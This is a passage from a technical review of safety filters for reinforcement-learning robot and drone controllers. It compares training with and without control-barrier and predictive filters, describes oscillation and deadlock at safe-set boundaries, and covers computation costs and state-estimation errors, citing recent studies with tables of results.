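where v is the velocity the policy proposed. Both terms are zero when the filter has nothing to correct. The first then falls in proportion to the excess approach speed, and the second falls towards −1 as the correction grows. The first term makes small errors costly. With σ = 0.5, a proposal 0.1 metres per second too fast receives −0.14, where a plain squared penalty would give −0.01. In the navigation test, Yang and colleagues multiplied this reward by 100, so the small error costs 14 points. Moving towards the goal at full speed earns 20 per step.

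The test used a flat simulated world with random obstacles, starting points and goals. Yang and colleagues trained with PPO in four ways and measured how often the finished policy reached its goal in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

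The filter-only policy performed almost perfectly with its filter but worse than an ordinary policy once the filter was removed. While the filter was on, the policy never incurred the ordinary reward's penalty for collisions.

In this test, almost all of the policy's ability to succeed without a filter came from the safety reward (last column). Adding the reward raised unfiltered success by 40.5 points when the policy was trained without a filter and by 54.0 points when it was trained with one. Training with the filter lowered unfiltered success by 12.7 points without the safety reward and raised it by 0.8 points with the reward. The 0.8-point gain is within sampling error, since the standard error of the difference between two rates near 92%, with 1,000 tests each, is about 1.2 points.

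The filter may have helped more when the dynamics were uncertain. Yang and colleagues added a random disturbance to the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. Without the filter at test time, the success rate was 91.7% after training with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6% after training with the reward alone. The 4.1-point gap is three times its standard error, but that error reflects only the choice of test environments. A second training run might give a different gap, and Yang and colleagues report a single figure for each method. The filter's benefits during training are clearer, since it prevented safety violations and made learning faster.

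Even the best policy failed more often without its filter. Its failure rate rose about sevenfold, from 1.0% to 7.3% (from 10 to 73 in 1,000 environments). With the random disturbance, it rose from 1.0% to 8.3%.

Yang and colleagues then ran policies without a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In one task, the robot slowed down or changed direction when its commanded velocity would have taken it into an obstacle. In another, it climbed stairs indoors and outdoors with no camera view of the steps. For stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next vertical face, to discourage the robot from stubbing its toe during training. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high with the CBF-RL policy, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without CBF-RL. These trials show that a policy can transfer to a real robot without a filter, but Yang and colleagues do not say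 how many trials they ran or how many failed. The comparison policy was trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward, so the trials do not show how much each contributed.

The safety reward worked in navigation, but other rewards may not be able to replace a filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies that choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. It reports that a reward for approaching a stable state could not match training with a filter. Policies trained with neither the filter nor the intervention penalty had to act more often, and in a cart-and-pole task their average interval between actions fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds. The test removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

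### Teaching the policy about states the filter prevents

Rewards can correct a policy only in the states it visits, so they can't correct it in the most dangerous states, which a filter keeps it from reaching. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of simulated robots that must cross an area without colliding. The filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, but each finished policy can use only its own robot's sensors.

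Gadipudi and colleagues generate near-collision states artificially, for example by placing two robots close together and moving them towards each other. They calculate what the filter would output in each state if a simple goal-seeking controller proposed the action, and train the policy to give the same output. No robot has to enter these states during training. They combine this step, which they call distillation, with implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions that appear in the data and so avoids assigning high values to actions that the filter never let through.

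To find out which part mattered, they trained variants with three robots and four obstacles and tested them with no filter, both in that setting and with 16 robots and two obstacles. These are the shares of episodes with a collision:

| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft Actor-Critic with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
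| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

With three robots, policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic alone reached every goal but collided almost every time. Distillation eliminated those collisions, which supports the view that missing states are a main cause of dependence on the filter. In the larger team, distillation alone was the safest variant, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method.

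Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors by the unfiltered policy do not accumulate. Let ν be the amount by which its action violates the barrier condition. For robots whose velocity the policy sets directly, each time step satisfies

h_next ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − νΔt.

If ν never exceeds some bound ν_max, then h never falls below −ν_max/α, however long the robot runs. With α at 3 per second and a safety margin of 7.5 centimetres around each obstacle, an error that stays below 0.225 metres per second cannot cause a collision. The error has to stay below that limit in every state the robots reach, which training can encourage but not ensure. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the table above, the corresponding bound can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for their safety comes from tests. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small quadrotors and no filter, every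 quadrotor reached its goal without contact.

In the same study, Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt CBF-RL with Soft Actor-Critic. It worked about as well as their own method for one robot, but with three acceleration-controlled robots and four obstacles, there were collisions in 44% of unfiltered episodes when the robots sensed only their surroundings and 67% when they observed everything. Only about 12% of the robots reached their goals, and few did so even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the safety reward, which discourages robots from approaching any obstacle, even though every route through a crowd requires it. Yang and colleagues used PPO and one robot at a time, so these results limit how far CBF-RL generalises but do not contradict Yang and colleagues' measurements.

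Training towards the filter's corrections can also work better than a penalty when a policy learns from demonstrations. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained a simulated racing car to imitate a driver whose actions were not always safe. One method added a weighted penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation objective. The other alternated one step of imitation with several steps that moved the network's actions towards the filter's corrected versions. Without a filter, plain imitation broke the constraints in 15% of episodes and the alternating method in 1%. The penalty method, at its best weight, broke them about six times as often as the alternating method. The alternating method's lap times matched those of plain imitation. Cao and Borrelli prove that this method converges to safe actions on the training states under certain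 conditions, but they acknowledge that racing does not meet them. They attribute the gain to the data that the car collected during training.

### Failures that a short test can miss

Comparing a controller with its filter on and off requires measuring safety separately from task success. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested policies on real robots and found that, with the filter off, they completed the task in 79% of attempts on average, but never without a safety violation. Averages can also hide cases where the filter causes harm. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) therefore compared matched pairs of episodes, with and without a filter, for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. In one set of 210 pairs, a filter with an exact simulator made 55 unsafe episodes safe and one safe episode unsafe.

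Rare failures are harder to find. In the pendulum study by Hamilton and colleagues, the Soft Actor-Critic policies trained behind a filter without a penalty had almost the same average return with the filter on (984) as with it off (983). But the unfiltered episodes lasted 199.807 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1001. These figures are consistent with exactly one failure in 1,000 tests, in which the rod left the permitted range after 7 steps. A test of 100 episodes would probably have missed it.

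A larger test reduces this risk only for the conditions it samples. The distilled policies of Gadipudi and colleagues had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes when they used local sensing. If those episodes are independent, the true collision rate could still be about 1 in 600. The test also covered only teams of up to three robots in the kinds of scene used for training. Policies from the same study collided in 7% of episodes with teams of 16.

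## How well do policies perform when the filter stays?

If the filter stays on permanently, a policy's dependence on it does no harm, but the machine may perform worse. One objection to permanent filters is that, during training, they block actions the policy could have learned from, so the policy may learn a poorer strategy. The other is that they keep interrupting the policy in operation. Oh and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the view that hard safety limits hold back learning and final performance. They cite three more that report policies oscillating because they repeatedly choose actions that the filter overrides.

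Oh and colleagues proved that an optimal policy combined with a perfect filter performs as well as the best safe policy. Their theorem does not cover learned filters that make errors, the speed of training, or policies trained without the filter and combined with it only afterward.

Experiments should also judge a filtered policy against the best safe policy. An unfiltered policy may earn part of its return through unsafe actions, such as cutting a corner through a forbidden area, and any working filter will remove that part. A drop in return when the filter is turned on therefore counts against the filter only if some safe policy could have earned more than the filtered one.

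### Training and running with one filter

Oh and colleagues tried imperfect filters on two simulated driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In one, a small car drives to a fixed goal inside a square wall without touching the wall or four pillars. In the other, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The car has dozens of sensor readings, too many for an exact calculation of the safe set, so Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to obtain a fallback policy and an estimate of how safe each state is. They built two filters from these parts:

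- The value-based filter relies on the estimate alone, and gives control to the fallback policy when the estimate is too low.
- The rollout-based filter is a predictive filter. It simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and requires the car to come safely to a stop, so it is safe even where the estimate is wrong.

Policies were trained behind each filter with Soft Actor-Critic and compared with two methods that had no filter. One was ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost of violations within a set limit. Each method ran with five random seeds.

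The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. On the circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and finished with a significantly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy exploring at high speed near a wall wastes much of its training on crashes, which the filter prevents. On the goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter helped less. CPO had a lower return than the filtered policies within the training budget on both tasks. With longer training, it caught up on the goal task but stayed below the policy with the rollout-based filter on the circle task.

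These results contradict the claim that a filter must hold back learning, but the comparison leaves out the training of the fallback policy. That training took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times the number allotted to each task, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The speed advantage is therefore clearest for a developer who already has a filter or will reuse it for several tasks. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations.

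On a simpler problem, filtered policies scored almost as well as the best safe controller. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, simulated an object on a line that must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward is highest at 2 units. The policy controls the object's acceleration. They calculated the best safe controller exactly, and it scored −219.37. A PPO policy trained behind an exact barrier filter scored −219.40, and one trained behind a filter learned from data scored −220.64, less than 1% short of the optimum. Both policies kept the object safe from every starting state where safety was possible.

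Policies trained with a poor filter did much worse. Zhang and colleagues built a third filter from a simplified model in which the policy sets the velocity directly, with no limit on acceleration. When the filter was set cautiously, the policy scored −241.39, about 10% below the optimum. When the filter was set more loosely, the policy scored −187.46, better than any safe controller could, because it left the permitted region in every episode.

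### Adding the filter after training

A developer may also train a policy without a filter and add one for deployment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared this with training with the filter in place, using a game between two simulated four-legged robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot tries to reach a line within a time limit while the other defends it, which brings them into close contact more often.

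Wu and colleagues learned the filter by training a fallback policy and a safety critic against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. At each time step, the filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one that the critic rates as safe, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. Their method, Safety to Competence, trains the game policy behind this filter and keeps the filter on afterwards. They also trained policies with four unfiltered methods and entered each in the tournament twice, without the filter and with it. Every entry had five training seeds and played 31,200 games. Where a cell shows two figures, the first is without the filter and the second with it:

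| Training | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: safe games | Asymmetric: games won | Asymmetric: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter, which stays on | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 84.2% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 46.0% | 69.7% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% / 53.5% | 75.9% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 41.6% | 68.9% / 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% / 40.5% | 65.3% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 30.6% | 46.9% / 71.4% |
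| Self-adjusting penalty | 37.2% / 44.6% | 69.1% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 49.5% | 67.6% / 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, the late filter raised safe rates by up to 22.4 points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points in either direction. Two of these policies became about as safe as the one trained behind the filter but won far fewer games. Wu and colleagues explain that the late-filtered policies never learned to work with the filter. In some states they kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

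The late filter did more harm in the asymmetric game, where it lowered the win rate of three of the four policies. The policy whose training episodes ended at a violation had its win rate fall by 22 points and became no safer. That drop is nearly four times its standard error, estimated from the spread between training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table also shows how far a learned filter can be from a perfect one. With a perfect filter, every policy would play safely in every game that starts in the safe set, but even the policy trained behind this filter broke a safety rule in about one game in ten. In the asymmetric game, safe rates with the same filter ranged from 69.1% to 87.9% depending on the policy, and the policy trained behind the filter did best. The usual argument that a filter protects the machine whatever the policy does requires a filter that has been proven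 safe. With a learned filter, safety still depends partly on whether the policy leads the robot into situations that the filter misjudges.

Wu and colleagues extended the optimality theorem to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing policy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. The proof does not cover reckless opponents, but the tournament included unfiltered ones. The strongest opponent beat the policy trained behind the filter by a net 11% of games and the other policies by 54% to 75%.

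In trials with a real robot and a human opponent, the policy trained with the filter succeeded in 7 of 10 rounds as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The best unfiltered policy succeeded in 5 as attacker and 6 as defender. Ten rounds in each role are too few to tell whether this difference is due to chance. Wu and colleagues did not test filters added after training on the real robot.

### How much does training with the filter add?

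The tournament suggests a large benefit from training behind the filter, but a drone experiment found a smaller one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained PPO policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the course, so perfect tracking was unsafe. Training with the predictive filter included two other changes, a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction and a rule that every episode begins in a state the filter can keep safe. The highest possible return was 250, and these are the averages over five seeds:

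| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only after training lowered the unpenalised policy's score by 22 points, some of which it had gained by flying outside the limits. Training with the filter recovered 14 of those points, while penalising violations instead, with no filter in training, recovered 10. The difference of about 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 14 across seeds and starting positions. Tests on a real drone followed the same pattern. The return, out of a possible 375, was 264 for the unpenalised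 policy with the filter added after training, 312 for a penalised one and 316 for the best policy trained with the filter.

The clearer benefits came during training. The filter nearly eliminated violations, and the rest occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution. Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starting states also passed a return of 200 in 40% of the time steps that ordinary training needed, although each step took longer to compute.

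The table also shows that the best training settings depend on whether the filter will stay. A correction weight of 1 gave the highest return with the filter on, but that policy was almost useless without it. A weight of 10 lowered the return with the filter on by about 3 points. Without the filter, that policy tracked the course equally well on average but still broke the constraints. A developer who is sure to keep the filter can use the lower weight and accept that the policy depends on it.

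In other tasks, training without the filter reduces performance much more. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the policy through their learned filter, its return in a circle-driving task from the same benchmark fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and its safe rate fell from 100% to 98.4%. Part of this loss may come from a worse filter. The filter learned from data that the policy generated, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a policy that does not adapt to the filter generates many unsafe actions, which make a good filter harder to learn. The circle task also rewards speed close to a wall, so an unadapted policy probably conflicts with the filter more often there than on a course that barely crosses the limits.

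### Filters that forbid too much

An overcautious filter lowers the return even if the policy never does anything wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured this on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping every part of its body out of protected zones, which stood for people. They added a barrier filter to a finished walking policy and varied α, which sets how fast the robot may approach a zone. At α = 0 it may not get any closer at all. They compared the results, over 4,096 episodes each, with their own policy and learned filter:

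| Filter | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned filter, policy trained behind it | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The strictest barrier filter reduced the return by 14%, while the filter with α = 1 reduced it by less than 3%. Adding the α = 1 filter late also came close to training the policy behind a filter, with the same return and about 12 unsafe episodes instead of 2. A developer who can tune a filter well may therefore lose little by adding it late, at least when the policy can easily go around the danger.

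Sometimes safety and the task conflict, and no filter can preserve both. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues pushed the humanoid at the start of each episode. Their policy and learned filter kept it out of the protected zones in 85.5% of episodes, partly by letting it fall away from them, and earned a return of 80. The strictest barrier filter kept it out in 84.5%, with a return of 116. The difference in safety is within sampling error, but the return with the learned filter was almost a third lower. The learned filter's main advantage was in episodes that every method failed, where the robot intruded about a tenth less deeply than with the strictest barrier filter.

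### Oscillation at the boundary

Repeated interventions can also make a machine swing back and forth. The chatter of the Simplex switch also occurs with filters that make the smallest correction, because the policy steers back toward the boundary after each correction. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) studied this problem in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, and *Safety Filtering While Training* builds on that study.

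Oscillation is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. The filter's guarantee holds only if the error in its model of the machine stays within a limit, which engineers usually estimate from ordinary motion. Rapid reversals may produce errors beyond that limit and carry the machine over the safety boundary.

A predictive filter usually minimises only the correction to the next action. It may therefore let the machine come very close to the boundary and then correct it sharply. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the objective to cover the next M steps:

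minimise Σ w(j) ‖π(x_j) − u_j‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1.

Here π(x_j) is the action that the policy would propose in the predicted state x_j, u_j is the action that the filter plans instead, and w(j) is the weight on that step. The safety constraints stay the same, so the filter's safety guarantee still holds. With M = 1, this is the ordinary filter. With a larger M, the filter makes a small correction now to avoid larger ones later. On a real quadrotor, raising M from 1 to 10 reduced the average swing near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

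Training can reduce oscillation too. In the simulated figure-eight flights, policies trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 changed their commands less than half as fast as the unpenalised policy with a filter added after training. Higher weights made the flight even smoother. Training without the filter also made the flight smoother when violations carried a large penalty.

### Resting points short of the goal

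A barrier filter can also stop a machine permanently before it reaches its goal. For example, a policy might directly set the velocity of a robot on a flat floor, with the goal at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). From any point (x, y), the policy proposes the velocity (−x, −ky), where k is how strongly it corrects sideways errors. At (4, 0), on the edge of the obstacle farthest from the goal, the policy proposes (−4, 0), straight into the obstacle. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which here is all of it, so the robot stops.

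Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that every new resting point lies on the boundary of the safe set, at a point where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the policy would cause. Changing α does not move these points.

Whether the robot gets stuck depends on how it moves near the resting point. Suppose it touches the obstacle at an angle θ from (4, 0), measured around the obstacle's centre. The filter leaves only the motion along the edge, and the speed in the direction of increasing θ is

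sin θ × (3 − (k − 1) cos θ).

With k = 1 the speed is 3 sin θ, so a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and goes on to the goal. A robot gets stuck only if it arrives exactly on the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre. With k = 5 the speed is negative for small positive θ, so a robot anywhere within about 41 degrees of (4, 0) slides back to that point and stays there. The same policy would reach the goal from everywhere if there were no obstacle.

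For machines that move in a plane, Mestres and colleagues show that an obstacle of limited size always produces an odd number of new resting points, and therefore at least one. In the best case that point is unstable, as it is for k = 1, and a small disturbance frees the robot. With k = 5 there are three: the trap at (4, 0) and an unstable point 41 degrees to either side. They also found that filtered machines can circle indefinitely or drift away without limit, but suitable filter settings rule out the circling in planar systems.

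Adapting the controller to the filter can remove the traps. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, simulated the filtered machine from many starting points and tuned the controller, α and the filter's weighting of corrections together so that more trajectories reached the goal. In their hardest example, with five elliptical obstacles in a box, the original controller had three traps. After tuning, only unstable resting points remained, and the machine reached the goal from every starting point they sampled. All their examples were planar and used linear controllers, not neural networks.

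Tuning does not always help. Mestres and colleagues describe a non-convex obstacle, one with a hollow in its outline, that creates a trap for every controller that would reach the goal without the filter. A policy trained with the filter on does not have to be able to reach the goal without it, so it might still learn a way around such an obstacle.

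## What does a filter cost to run?

Besides any loss of task performance, a filter takes computing time at every step and needs accurate state estimates. When those estimates are noisy, it intervenes by mistake. Engineers also have to maintain the fallback controller and the model it depends on.

### The time budget of a control loop

A control loop that runs at 50 hertz gives the computer 20 milliseconds per time step to read the sensors, estimate the state, run the policy and the filter, and send the executed action to the motors. If the action is late, the machine usually keeps applying the previous one. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in one step, so an action that was safe when the filter computed it may be unsafe when it takes effect. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*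 that the usual analysis of barrier filters ignores this delay.

All the computation in a control loop has to fit within the time step. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) tested a predictive controller with a learned safe set on a real robot with a time step of 10 milliseconds. The optimisation alone finished within 8.29 milliseconds in 99% of steps. With the target update and the checks on predicted states included, 99% of steps finished within 11.2 milliseconds, and only 92% met the 10-millisecond deadline. Much of the excess probably came from running the loop in Python, which is slow.

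Average computation times can hide the slow steps that cause accidents. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) simulated a quadrotor that had to move abruptly to a point 2.9 metres away. Its predictive controller ran at 50 hertz, or once every 20 milliseconds, and solved the same kind of optimisation problem as a predictive filter. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, the median calculation took less than 3 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was between 37 and 148 milliseconds, depending on the version of the controller.

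All four versions completed the 20-second flight when commands took effect instantly, but all four failed within 4 seconds when Dao and colleagues replayed the delays measured on the Raspberry Pi. One had missed only 1.6% of its deadlines over the full flight, but the misses came close together while the drone was recovering from the abrupt move. The delays came from the solver, which typically needed about 25 iterations but occasionally reached its limit of 4,000.

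A filter may take longer on a later step than on any step in a test. For some solvers, engineers can calculate the worst-case time in advance. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) reports a certificate of this worst-case time for a quadratic-program solver on the microcontroller of a very small drone.

### What each design has to compute

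A barrier filter with one safety condition and no limits on the action takes the least computation. The formula that CBF-RL uses in training gives this filter's correction directly, with about 3n multiplications and one division for an action with n components.

Limits on the action complicate this. Suppose two motors accept commands between −1 and 1, the policy proposes (0.8, 0), and safety requires the commands to add up to at least 1.6. The formula gives (1.2, 0.4), which the first motor cannot execute. Cutting its command to 1 leaves a total of 1.4, which is unsafe. The nearest safe action is (1, 0.6). *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives a procedure that sets such commands to their limits and shifts the shortfall to the others. It needs at most n passes if the proposal is within the limits,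 but it handles only one safety condition. General-purpose solvers handle more, but they iterate until the error is small enough, so the number of steps has no direct bound.

If a neural network represents the barrier function, the filter must also evaluate the network and its rate of change at every step, which takes both memory and time. *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) compares two ways of doing this evaluation on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller. The standard method stores results from every layer. Kamaldar's alternative stores at most four numbers per neuron of the widest layer, however deep the network is, but its most compact form was slower in all three experiments.

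Simulating a backup manoeuvre takes more computation. In *FastBridge*, Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026) flew a real quadrotor with a filter that predicts 12 state variables along the manoeuvre. It also calculates 144 sensitivities, which describe how a small change in the current state affects the later path. The filter then accounts for 87,356 obstacles, which are the ellipsoids that make up a 3D reconstruction of the room, and solves a quadratic program to find the smallest correction.

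A predictive filter that optimises its backup plan has to choose a whole sequence of actions. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes one that plans 80 steps ahead for a car's steering, along with two quadratic-program filters. One of these solves its program at every step. The other uses solutions computed in advance, so the machine only has to look up the one that applies. The table combines these measurements with those of Kamaldar and Tscholl and colleagues:

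| Filter | Machine and computer | Time per step | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed quadratic program | Electric motor on a test bench | 0.028 ms at most | 0.15 ms |
| Learned barrier function | Three nonlinear systems, on a microcontroller | 0.10–0.52 ms at most, without sensing | 1 or 4 ms |
| Quadratic program solved online | Simulated chain of five pendulums, 10 state variables | 3.4 ms on average | 100 ms |
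| Predictive filter | Simulated car steering, 6 state variables | 5.95 ms | 50 ms |
| Simulated backup manoeuvre | Real quadrotor, 12 state variables, on a laptop | 34.3 ms on average, 72.1 ms at most | 50 ms |

Most of the filters in the table fit their budgets easily. The quadrotor filter exceeded its budget in 7 of 4,092 steps, and it ran on a laptop on the ground, not on the drone. The table does not rank the designs, because the machines and computers differ.

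A filter can take more time than the policy. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which adds a filter to already trained car-following policies, the filter used 1.59 of the 1.99 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor. Using a filter during training also slows training down. In the simulated figure-eight flights of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a training step took 2.3 milliseconds without the filter and 11.6 to 14.6 with it. In a slower simulator that also ran the drone's internal software, the difference was only about 2 milliseconds in 16.

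### State estimates and false interventions

An error in the state estimate can make a filter intervene too late or unnecessarily. When the car is at distance 4 from the wall and moving at speed 2, the barrier filter lets it hold its speed but not accelerate. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, the calculated limit on acceleration varies between −0.25 and 0.25. A reading that is too high lets the car speed up when it should not, and one that is too low makes it brake unnecessarily.

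The designer can rule out the dangerous errors by assuming the wall is 0.5 closer than measured. The limit then varies between −0.5 and 0, so the car may brake at up to half strength when it could have kept its speed.

Without such a margin, a barrier filter may leave no room for error. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports minimum clearances of 0 to 1 millimetre in simulation. Tscholl and colleagues, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, flew real quadrotors in rooms where a motion-capture system measured each drone's position. Outdoors, a drone has to rely on its own sensors and satellite navigation.

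### Small drones with degraded satellite navigation

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) studied a case in which position errors matter much more than computing time. They simulated about 65 delivery drones on fixed routes that cross and merge over a city. Once per second, each drone's policy chooses to hold its speed or to raise or lower it by about 2.6 metres per second. Two drones within 100 metres of each other count as a near mid-air collision. The policy had learned from accurate positions, and they did not retrain it.

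Tall buildings and deliberate interference can corrupt satellite navigation. Zongo and Wei modelled this as

reported state = (1 − R) × true state + R × false state,

where R runs from 0 (a clean signal) to 1. The false state may be off by 60 metres along each axis and by 2 metres per second in speed. It is chosen as an adversary would choose it, to make drones look farther apart than they are and closing drones look as if they were separating.

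The filter does not know R, so the designer sets an assumed maximum. With a maximum of 0.7, each drone could be 42 metres from its reported position along each axis, and two drones could be 84 metres closer along that axis than they appear. Zongo and Wei calculated this worst case for each pair and used it in two ways:

- The *action filter* is a barrier filter. It predicts the effect of each of the three actions one second ahead and executes the permitted action closest to the policy's choice. Its function h combines the distance between the drones with the rate at which they approach each other.
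- The *observation filter* gives the worst-case positions and speeds to the policy and executes whatever the policy then proposes. It is not a safety filter in the strict sense, because it never replaces an action.

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes per setting. The action filter brought no measurable improvement. At the most cautious setting, it overrode nearly 100% of decisions when the signal was almost clean, because the assumed errors made danger appear everywhere. The observation filter, with an assumed maximum of 0.7, greatly reduced near-collisions per episode:

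| Actual degradation R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The average rate across all levels of degradation fell from 0.24 to 0.02. With a clean signal, it rose from 2 to 8 events in 100 episodes. This suggests that false alarms can cause conflicts, but the increase is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The observation filter also makes drones slow down earlier and more often. The average minimum separation grew from 250 to 375 metres, but Zongo and Wei did not measure how much longer the flights took.

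The paper argues that the action filter failed because it looks only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of speed changes. Each override interrupts such a sequence. Some action almost always met the barrier condition, so a lack of safe options was not the cause. Giving more weight to the approach rate made the filter intervene earlier but worsened the results, and at the highest weight the drones did worse than with no filter.

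The study is weak evidence against action filters in general. Its action filter was designed by hand, added after training and limited to three coarse actions, one of which changes the gap between two drones by at most 2.6 metres within the filter's one-second horizon. The observation filter cannot guarantee safety by itself, because it protects the drones only if the policy responds well to the danger it is shown.

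### Maintaining the fallback controller and the model

The fallback controller has to work at any moment, even when the machine is impaired. Dao and colleagues compared two fallbacks for steps in which the optimiser fails. One could change its commands freely, and the other had to keep each command close to the last one. With full motor power, the unrestricted fallback completed all four simulated flights and the restricted one completed none. When the motors were limited to lifting 1.1 times the drone's weight, down from 2.6, the unrestricted fallback failed every flight and the restricted one completed one of four. These are single runs, but they show why engineers should retest a fallback when motors wear out or the payload grows.

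The filter's model needs upkeep for the same reason. Before their flights, Tscholl and colleagues measured how far the quadrotor's hovering thrust and torque differed from the model, and corrected the backup manoeuvre to match. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fitted their filter's model to simulated flights for training and again to real flights for operation. On the real drone, the largest one-step prediction error was 0.1267. Because the data contained many outliers, they set the filter's error bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, 0.0515, rather than at the largest error. The larger bound would have made the filter more cautious, but the safety guarantee with the smaller bound does not cover the largest errors.

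This upkeep replaces re-verifying the policy after every update. But the model must also cover the surroundings. For a car, these include other road users, whose movements nobody can predict with certainty (Krasowski, 2024, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*).

### Can a humanoid robot afford a filter?

The humanoid in the CBF-RL trials walked and climbed stairs without a filter. The reason Yang and colleagues give for removing it is that a policy that does not account for its filter may behave too conservatively, not that the robot lacks computing time. Their correction formula takes so little computation that almost any robot could run it.

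Measuring the distance that goes into the formula is harder. A simulator provides the distance from the foot to the next stair directly, but the real robot could not see the stairs, so it could not have run the same filter however fast its processor was. A legged robot can run a filter when it can obtain the necessary state, as Wu and colleagues' four-legged robot did in its games against a human. A humanoid has more joints and falls more easily, so their result does not show what running a filter for its whole body would require.

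### Cheaper designs and what they give up

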